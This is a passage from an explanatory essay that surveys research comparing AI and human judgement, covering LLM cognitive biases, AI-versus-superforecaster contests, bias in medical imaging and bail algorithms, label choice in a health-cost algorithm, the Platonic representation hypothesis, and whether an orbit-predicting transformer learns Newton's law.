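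Lehr and colleagues caution that the comparison with people is not exact, because the human participants rated single faces instead of choosing between two. People's ratings also vary a great deal. The differences between the faces explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but less than 4% of the variation in people's. So the model may apply the same mistaken rule as people but much more consistently. The consistency that Kahneman praised in equations does not help when the rule is wrong.

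GPT-5's results show that newer models don't always have weaker biases, but *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found an improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Both models rated guilt in six simplified Polish criminal cases. Their ratings depended on whether the incriminating evidence came before or after the exonerating evidence, though less so for GPT-5.2. Instructions to think carefully or act as a legal expert didn't reliably remove this bias, which human judges also have.

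*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that models' biases were often larger than those of practising doctors.

### Whether fewer biases mean better decisions

This research usually aims to find biases and remove them. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026), three psychologists question this aim. They argue that many human biases are adaptations that work well in particular circumstances, and that removing them doesn't make a system neutral. For example, a self-driving car that is about to hit three pedestrians could swerve and hit one instead. Doing nothing fits a bias towards inaction, and swerving reflects a view about what matters, so neither choice is neutral.

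Dentella and colleagues also discuss a patient who prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. The two are equally good, so the preference does no harm, and a doctor might have a good reason to choose the more positive wording. But the bias that psychologists demonstrate with this example can do harm in a slightly different case. If the survival rate were 88%, a patient guided by the wording would choose the worse treatment.

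In the best-known defence of simple rules, Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that a rule that ignores most of the available information can predict better than one that uses it all, because ignoring information can reduce variance by more than it increases squared bias. For example, someone guessing which of two cities is larger might check only whether each has a major airport. A formula that weighs a dozen clues could do worse if it were fitted to just a few cities, because its weights would reflect coincidences among them.

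This is a good argument for ignoring weak evidence, but it doesn't support every human bias. Anchoring on a random number lets useless information in. Suppose a model's estimate rises by 0.3 for every unit of a random number with a standard deviation of 100. The number then adds 30², or 900, to the variance of the estimates without making them more accurate. But if the number is an independent estimate from someone equally well informed, moving halfway towards it would halve the variance of the error, so whether anchoring helps depends on where the number came from.

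Takenami and colleagues ran negotiations that show how much anchoring can cost a buyer. In some of them, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. If the seller's target was $100 and the buyer's was $70, GPT-4o's average results correspond to a price of about $92 without this instruction and almost $100 with it. Warning the buyer about the tactic lowered the price only to about $98. A company that used such a model as a buyer would have good reason to want it to be less susceptible to anchoring.

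Reducing one bias can weaken a model's other abilities or make other biases worse. *CogBias* reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% by altering the internal activity of two models, Llama and Qwen. Llama's other abilities hardly suffered, but correcting judgement biases in Qwen lowered its scores on some other tests by up to 19 percentage points. Simply warning models about misleading shortcuts made their choices depend much less on the order of the options, but it made their judgement biases slightly worse.

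A lower bias score can accompany less accurate answers. When Jhang had models answer probability problems on smaller response scales, far fewer of their answers matched a percentage in the question, a possible sign of less anchoring, but their average error increased. Jhang points out that the models may have been no less inclined to copy the percentage, because the smaller scale may just have made it harder to give as an answer.

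## Comparisons with people on real outcomes

The experiments on anchoring and faces compared a model's answers with a norm of reasoning or with other people's answers. When a prediction is about a later event, researchers can compare both the model's and the person's predictions with what happened. Forecasting contests do this most directly. This comparison is harder in medicine and the courts, where people's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded and what a machine learns to predict.

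### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely can expect 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she says 90%. The score also improves when forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. The rain program that gave 30% every day would average 0.21, and its updated version would average 0.16 despite its worse calibration.

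ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of future events. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, models can't have met the answers in training. Its main measure is the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the scale as running from 50 for always guessing even odds to 100 for perfect foresight. The two rain programs would score 54 and 60.

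Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Some market questions are much easier than others, so the contest subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's before calculating the index.

### The parity finding

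Superforecasters are people with the best forecasting records. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. The p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and those for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is close to significant, but a real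 difference could still have gone undetected. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no model had done before. The institute gives this some weight because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions depend mostly on looking up a lot of data.

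The human scores in the comparison date from July 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems have kept improving since then. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although earlier trials had found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

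Another problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the market price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. That price summarizes what other forecasters think. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score someone would get by submitting that price unchanged. The analysis is pseudonymous and has not been peer reviewed, but it uses the contest's published data and scoring rule.

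| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models did little better than someone who always guesses even odds. They also lacked the tools that competing systems use, so this result understates what a full forecasting system could do without the price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry did demonstrably better than the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

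The best humans and the best machine therefore both have a small advantage over the market price. Their scores also come from different questions. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, while AI systems have answered as many as 3,076 from many later rounds.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions matched the market but didn't beat it. Good Judgment says superforecasters did beat the market on these decisions. According to its own explanations, the AI system had relied heavily on market trackers. A system that relies this heavily on market prices will usually be accurate, but it will tend to be wrong when the market is wrong.

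### Contests against people who are still playing

The Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs each season, avoids the problem of the old baseline because people and AI systems enter at the same time. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Entrants forecast things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and earned more points for forecasts that were closer to the truth and stayed close for longer. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

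The result shows that an AI system can finish ahead of hundreds of entrants on questions that resolve within about four months. It can't show that AI beats the best people, because they may not have entered. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he considers them close, but compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

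FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on separate questions and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

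| Season | Bot team's average score | Was the professionals' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The points are based on the logarithm of the probability that a team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the right answer 73% and giving it 60%. A 0.26-point lead is the difference between 60.2% and 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten.

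The contest is the fairest of the three comparisons because it uses current professionals and gives both sides the same questions. But it is small. The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of almost five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

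Averaging helped the bots only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far below the team of ten. Including many weak forecasters can make a team's answer less accurate.

### What forecasting machines do differently

De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of work it can do. He argues that people often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take them too long, and that an AI system can do more of it. A system from Preseen, the company he works with, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He also lists common human faults, including overconfidence and mistakes with probability.

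This advantage is different from having no human prejudices, as a November 2026 Reuters analysis of fantasy football illustrates. People who play the game choose real footballers and earn points from their performances. One expert told Reuters that people are swayed by media stories and favourite players. Yet seven teams that followed chatbots' instructions averaged 499 points over eight weeks, about the same as the average human player's 502 and some 75 points below the average of the top thousand. A former champion said that models do worst at predicting which footballers will play, which depends on injuries and managers' choices.

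The comparison also doesn't fully separate people from machines, because top human forecasters already use AI for research, and AI systems use news that people wrote and prices that people set.

Most contest questions are also only about the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses harder ones, such as the conditional question of how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a perfect answer might not show whether the election result would cause the crash, since a weak economy could cause both. This is Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. The institute is therefore using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and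 see what happens.

Human and machine forecasters can also make the same mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. This works well in most fields but may work badly in one that is changing quickly.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

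A contest question has an agreed outcome, such as the price of oil on a given day. In medicine, researchers must first choose which recorded quantity counts as the right answer, and that choice can determine whether a machine improves on a doctor or imitates one.

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on a scale from 0 to 4 that British researchers published in 1957. Black patients in the United States tend to report more pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. This may be because some of their pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or because the grade misses a source of pain inside the knee.

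Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained a neural network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported. They then measured how much the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients with equally severe arthritis. It shrank by 9% when they used doctors' grades to measure severity, and by 43% when they used the network's predictions. The results for poorer and less educated patients were similar.

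This was possible because the network was trained on patients' reports, which didn't pass through the doctors' judgement. A network trained to predict doctors' grades might have been more consistent than any one doctor, as the equations that imitate clinicians are, but nothing in its training would have led it to use signs that the grading scale ignores. Pierson and colleagues found that the improvement also depended on training with a racially and socially diverse group of patients.

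Doctors use severity to decide who should have a knee replacement, so an incomplete measure of it can keep people from treatment. Reported pain is also an imperfect standard, because two people with the same damage may feel different amounts of pain or use the numbers on a questionnaire differently. The network learned to predict reported pain, so its predictions reflect those differences wherever they correlate with features of the X-ray.

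### Race in medical scans

One such clue could be race itself. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans in which human experts couldn't see it. They measured how often a network rated a randomly chosen patient of a given race as more likely to be of that race than a randomly chosen patient of another race, where chance is 0.5. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Body mass index, breast density and patients' diseases did not account for the result, and the networks could still predict race after the researchers removed much of the detail from the images.

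These networks detect something that people miss, which is one sense in which a machine can perceive more accurately. This doesn't show that they have found a biological essence of race, because race in the records is a social category that correlates with where people live, which hospital they attend and how staff take the scan. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, traced part of the signal to how hospitals take and process the images.

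The ability complicates the knee study. Suppose an X-ray contained no information about pain except a faint clue to the patient's race. A network trained to predict pain would learn to predict more of it for Black patients, because on average they report more. Comparing patients with the same predicted pain would then remove part of the racial gap, even though the network had learned nothing about their knees. Predictions would be better evidence of damage in the knee if they tracked pain among patients of the same race, or identified the more painful of one patient's two knees, since the patient's race and history are the same for both.

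Knee X-rays contain misleading clues. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on the same large collection that Pierson and colleagues had used. The networks scored 0.73 at predicting which patients avoided beer and 0.63 at predicting which avoided refried beans. No one thinks eating beans changes how a knee looks on an X-ray, so the networks were relying on other features of the images that happened to correlate with diet.

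Clues like these, which a doctor doesn't see, help a diagnosis only if they bear on the disease, and otherwise they can make it worse. If one hospital treats sicker patients, for example, a network may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks used demographic information as a shortcut to diagnose diseases. Engineers could correct for this in data like the training data, but the correction often failed at other hospitals.

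### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Every patient in the knee study reported a pain score, but in bail cases the judge's decision determines whether there is an outcome to learn from. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant until trial or keep them in jail. The court records whether released defendants come back, but nobody finds out whether those kept in jail would have.

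In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. The algorithm used the current charge and the defendant's criminal record and age, but not race.

The missing outcomes can bias the comparison in the algorithm's favor. Suppose 100 defendants have nearly identical files. The judge talks to them, releases 50 who seem reliable and jails the other 50. Five of those released (10%) miss their court date, and 20 of those jailed (40%) would have missed theirs. An algorithm given only the files and the outcomes of the released group will estimate that 10% of such defendants miss court, and it will recommend releasing all 100. If they were all released, 25% would miss court. The algorithm looks better than the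 judge only because the data leave out what the judge learned from talking to the defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. In New York, cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lenient and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. Suppose the algorithm then picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. All 900 were actually released, so the records include whether each one missed court. If 45 of the algorithm's 100 did, then only 90 of the remaining 800 did. That is 22 fewer than among the strict judge's 800, with the same number of people in jail.

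The comparison doesn't depend on what jailed defendants would have done, but for the same reason it can't be used to test whether the algorithm would be right to release someone whom even lenient judges jail. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files. In that simulation, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

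Some of the judges' errors are clear even without a simulation. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court.

Judges see the defendant in person, so they have information that the algorithm lacks, but it seems to mislead them as often as it helps. When Kleinberg and colleagues built a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the files, the model made better decisions than the judges did. Kahneman described the same pattern in clinicians. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found one likely source of the judges' errors. An algorithm that saw only the defendant's police photograph could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions to jail. An algorithm without the photograph can't make that mistake, but a language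 model that sees it might, given how strongly such models judge people by their faces.

### Objections to the bail study

Judges may have aims beyond the outcome the algorithm is trained to predict. They may care more about violence than about a missed court date, or hesitate to jail a single parent. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims, though they couldn't check any that weren't recorded in the data. They found that the algorithm could reduce every type of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

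The label also treats different events alike, since a defendant who flees the state and one who misses the bus to court have both failed to appear. Using arrests as the label has another weakness, because an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant did. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests on record for the same behaviour, and an algorithm that predicts arrests perfectly would overstate their risk of crime.

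A simulation in which the algorithm decides also differs from a courtroom, where it only advises the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule a risk score. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, partly because they made good use of information it didn't have. These results are evidence against both requiring judges to always follow the score and letting them ignore it whenever they like.

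The most direct test so far is less favourable to machines. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed an experiment that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. The experiment tested a simple points-based score in a different court and counted errors differently, so it doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues. But it does show that a gain in one simulation can't be assumed to hold for algorithms in general.

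Hospital records have a similar gap, since doctors learn whether a patient has a blocked artery only if they order a test. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) used patients' later outcomes to address this. Many patients whom the algorithm rated as high-risk left the emergency department untested and later had heart problems or died, so the doctors' decisions not to test them couldn't be explained simply by reassuring information missing from the file. Doctors also tested many low-risk patients who gained nothing from it, and seemed to give too much weight to textbook symptoms such as chest pain. In this case the algorithm identified risk that doctors had missed, despite the gap their testing decisions left in the records. The researchers could tell because later illness and death are recorded whether or not a doctor ordered the test.

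### Predicting cost in place of need

A complete set of outcomes can still mislead if it records the wrong thing. Many US health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program of this kind at a large hospital. The program didn't use race as an input, and it was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

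Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients in that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Black and white patients to whom the program gave the same score went on to cost about the same, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed little bias. But standards for bias can conflict, and the program was biased as a guide to illness because cost did not reflect illness equally in the two groups. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care.

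Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 of treatment. One lives near a clinic and gets all of it. The other can't take time off work, or has learned to distrust doctors, and gets $7,000 worth. A perfect predictor of cost will rank the second patient as less in need of help, so the programme would direct its extra care to the first, who already gets more.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions of the algorithm on the same patients and found that the choice of label changed who was placed in the highest-risk group. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

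The knee network and the cost program both learned from records without any instruction to treat people differently. Learning from patients' pain reports let the network get past a limitation in the doctors' grading scale. The cost program learned from medical bills, which reflected unequal access to care, so its scores did too. To predict which will happen, someone has to find out how the labels were produced and whose decisions affected them. Even a more powerful learner can't work this out from the labels alone, because unequal treatment and unequal illness can produce the same bills.

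The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it has a milder form of the same problem, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements, which depend less on billing. Black patients with the same score had worse results on these too, although blood test results are available only when someone has ordered the test.

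## Inspection of what models have learned inside

The program that predicted medical costs was accurate, and only a comparison with patients' health revealed its flaw. Researchers can also examine a system's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode its inputs. If models with different designs and different data all represented the world in the same way, one explanation would be that they had all learned what the world is like. But models can agree with one another and still be wrong, so researchers have also tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the laws that govern what it predicts.

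### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on enough of them learn to represent the world that produced them. The paper relates this to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come ever closer to the truth.

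Inside a model, each input becomes a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. The numbers in one model have no fixed relation to those in another, so researchers compare which inputs each model places close together. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks also had representations more similar to one another. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

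"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that different models come to represent data in similar ways for three reasons. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks favor simple patterns. The third reason is an inductive bias, so even on the paper's account, the data alone don't produce the agreement.

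### Comparing neighbours in two models

In a small invented example of the comparison, a vision model receives five pictures and a language model receives their captions. For simplicity, each model places its inputs along a line instead of in a space with many dimensions.

| Subject | Position in vision model | Nearest neighbour | Position in language model | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
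| Wolf | 0 | Dog | 0 | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | Wolf | 4 | Cat |
| Cat | 3 | Dog | 5 | Dog |
| Tractor | 10 | Bus | 30 | Bus |
| Bus | 12 | Tractor | 33 | Tractor |

The models disagree only about the dog, which looks like a wolf but which people write about together with cats. Four of the five nearest neighbours match, so the score is 0.8. If the two arrangements had nothing to do with each other, each neighbour would match one time in four, for a score of 0.25. In general, researchers look at the k nearest neighbours of each of n inputs:

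score = average of (number of neighbours in common / k)

and the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues' agreement scores for language and vision models rose to only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chance would give about 0.01 with ten nearest neighbours and 1,024 pictures, the set-up that later researchers adopted from them. The models therefore agree far more than unrelated ones would, but on average they share fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

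### A world in which nothing gets lost

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence. The argument depends on the idealised assumption that every event produces exactly one observation of each kind, such as one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same observation. Each kind of data then preserves all the information about events.

In such a world, they consider models that learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations that don't. With enough data, the similarity that the model gives to two observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

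log( P(a and b occur close together) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

If lightning and thunder occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 10, or about 2.3. A model trained on pictures and a model trained on sentences will both learn this number, because each picture and each sentence stands for exactly one event.

Real observations lose information. The shaded disc violates the assumption because a bump and a dent can produce the same picture. Huh and colleagues add that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore propose a weaker version, in which two models can agree only as far as their data share information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought the language models' representations closer to those of the vision models.

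### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Larger models usually encode each input with more numbers, which raises the score on many common similarity measures even for unrelated representations. They also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score by luck, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

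To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure gives 0.50 and that c is 0.45. The corrected score is only 0.09, because shuffled captions would have done almost as well.

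They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Some of their measures are global, meaning they compare the whole arrangement of points, including distances or similarities. The table shows how strongly each measure's score correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global, compares the similarities of all pairs) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
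| Procrustes distance (global, compares overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The corrected global scores no longer rose systematically with model size, but agreement on which items are neighbours remained and kept rising. Even among close neighbours, distances differed between models. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall structure would also have the same neighbours.

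*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied in September that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the global measures depend on distances or similar quantities. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. This measure finds the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each model, then counts the links the two models share.

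In the example above, both models link wolf to dog, dog to cat, cat to tractor and tractor to bus. But the gap between cat and tractor is 3.5 times the gap between dog and cat in the vision model, and 25 times in the language model. You et al. found something similar in real models. Agreement about links generally grew with the models' ability, even after Gröger's correction, but it weakened when the distances also had to match. This suggests that models share a pattern of connections that extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but not a set of distances.

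Some of their tests of distance are extremely strict. For each shared link, they multiply the credit by

exp( −|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled distances in the two models and τ sets the strictness. In their tolerant setting, τ is 1, and a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other still gets half credit. In the setting they call moderate, τ is 0.01, and a difference of just 1% reduces the credit to 37%. Models could fail that test and still agree about distances well enough for most practical purposes.

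### Why models might agree without being right

Models can agree with one another and still be wrong, because many learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures and can share the errors in them. Huh and colleagues accept a version of this point. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but to reflect them more accurately. They add that researchers often try to make AI resemble human thinking and favour designs that suit the available hardware, which could make models similar even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

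"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" includes an example that shows how a human filter could enter a shared representation. It compares an arrangement of colours based on how often they occur together in photographs with arrangements from language models. Both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive. But human colour perception doesn't simply follow the physics of light. Violet looks closer to red than green does, although violet and red are at opposite ends of the spectrum. People who see colour this way wrote the text, and engineers design cameras to record three bands of colour that suit human eyes, so the text and the photographs are not independent evidence of what colour is like.

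In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that different systems share a good deal of structure. In one study they review, Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to category names using only the arrangements inside a vision model and a language model, with no paired examples. They matched 51.1% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. But Ramidi and Scharp reject the conclusion that the shared structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. It could come from the methods that turn data into lists of numbers, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people produced all the data.

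Shared inductive biases can have the same effect as shared data. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, divide a representation into signal, bias and noise. The signal is the set of attributes an object has, such as a dog's fur and four legs. The bias comes from a model's design and training, and the noise from having too few examples. They cite evidence that models with similar training targets agree more, as one would expect if the target affects which attributes a model emphasises.

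Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The noise seems to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times as common has about a tenth of the noise. Agreement therefore indicates how much material the models had on a subject. If people have written a great deal about something and are mostly mistaken, that material will make the models agree on the mistake.

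In July 2026, Landau and Keren argued in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models can't even establish what their internal states represent. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a model enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a dog, but also when it receives a picture of a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the model is wrong about the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case the model is never wrong. A second model with the same pattern would match the first under either interpretation, so their similarity doesn't show which is correct.

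Landau and Keren favour theories on which the meaning of a state depends on its function. If a robot uses the state to decide when to fetch dog food, we have a reason to say that the state represents dogs and that the robot was wrong about the horse. They don't claim that models represent nothing, but they think the evidence fits the weaker conclusion that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This seems right to me, and it means that more of the same measurements won't settle whether the structures the models share represent the world accurately.

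Most of these measurements concern models that encode still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that the extension to models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored. What a model has learned about the world is easier to check in a simulation, where researchers know the laws because they wrote them.

### The orbit experiment

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which describes a force between all masses and applies to many things besides orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

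They first simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets stay where they are when predicting one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

Every learner has to favour some generalisations over others. To find out which ones a model favours, researchers can give it a few examples of a new task and see what it predicts for other cases. Vafa and colleagues then made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Every example paired part of an orbit with a number calculated from the true state of the system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Each dataset used a different formula. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, then had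 it predict the numbers for other orbits.

The transformer often gave different answers for orbits in very similar states, and similar answers for orbits in very different states. If it relied on Newton's quantities, it would give similar answers for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever formula it used.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the law of gravity itself:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program then searched for the formula that best described the transformer's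 predictions, a technique known as symbolic regression.

They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. To check the method, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple program given the true states, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

That check somewhat favored the simple program, which received each planet's mass directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so no learner could work it out from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths, but its formula, m₁ / eʳ, was also wrong.

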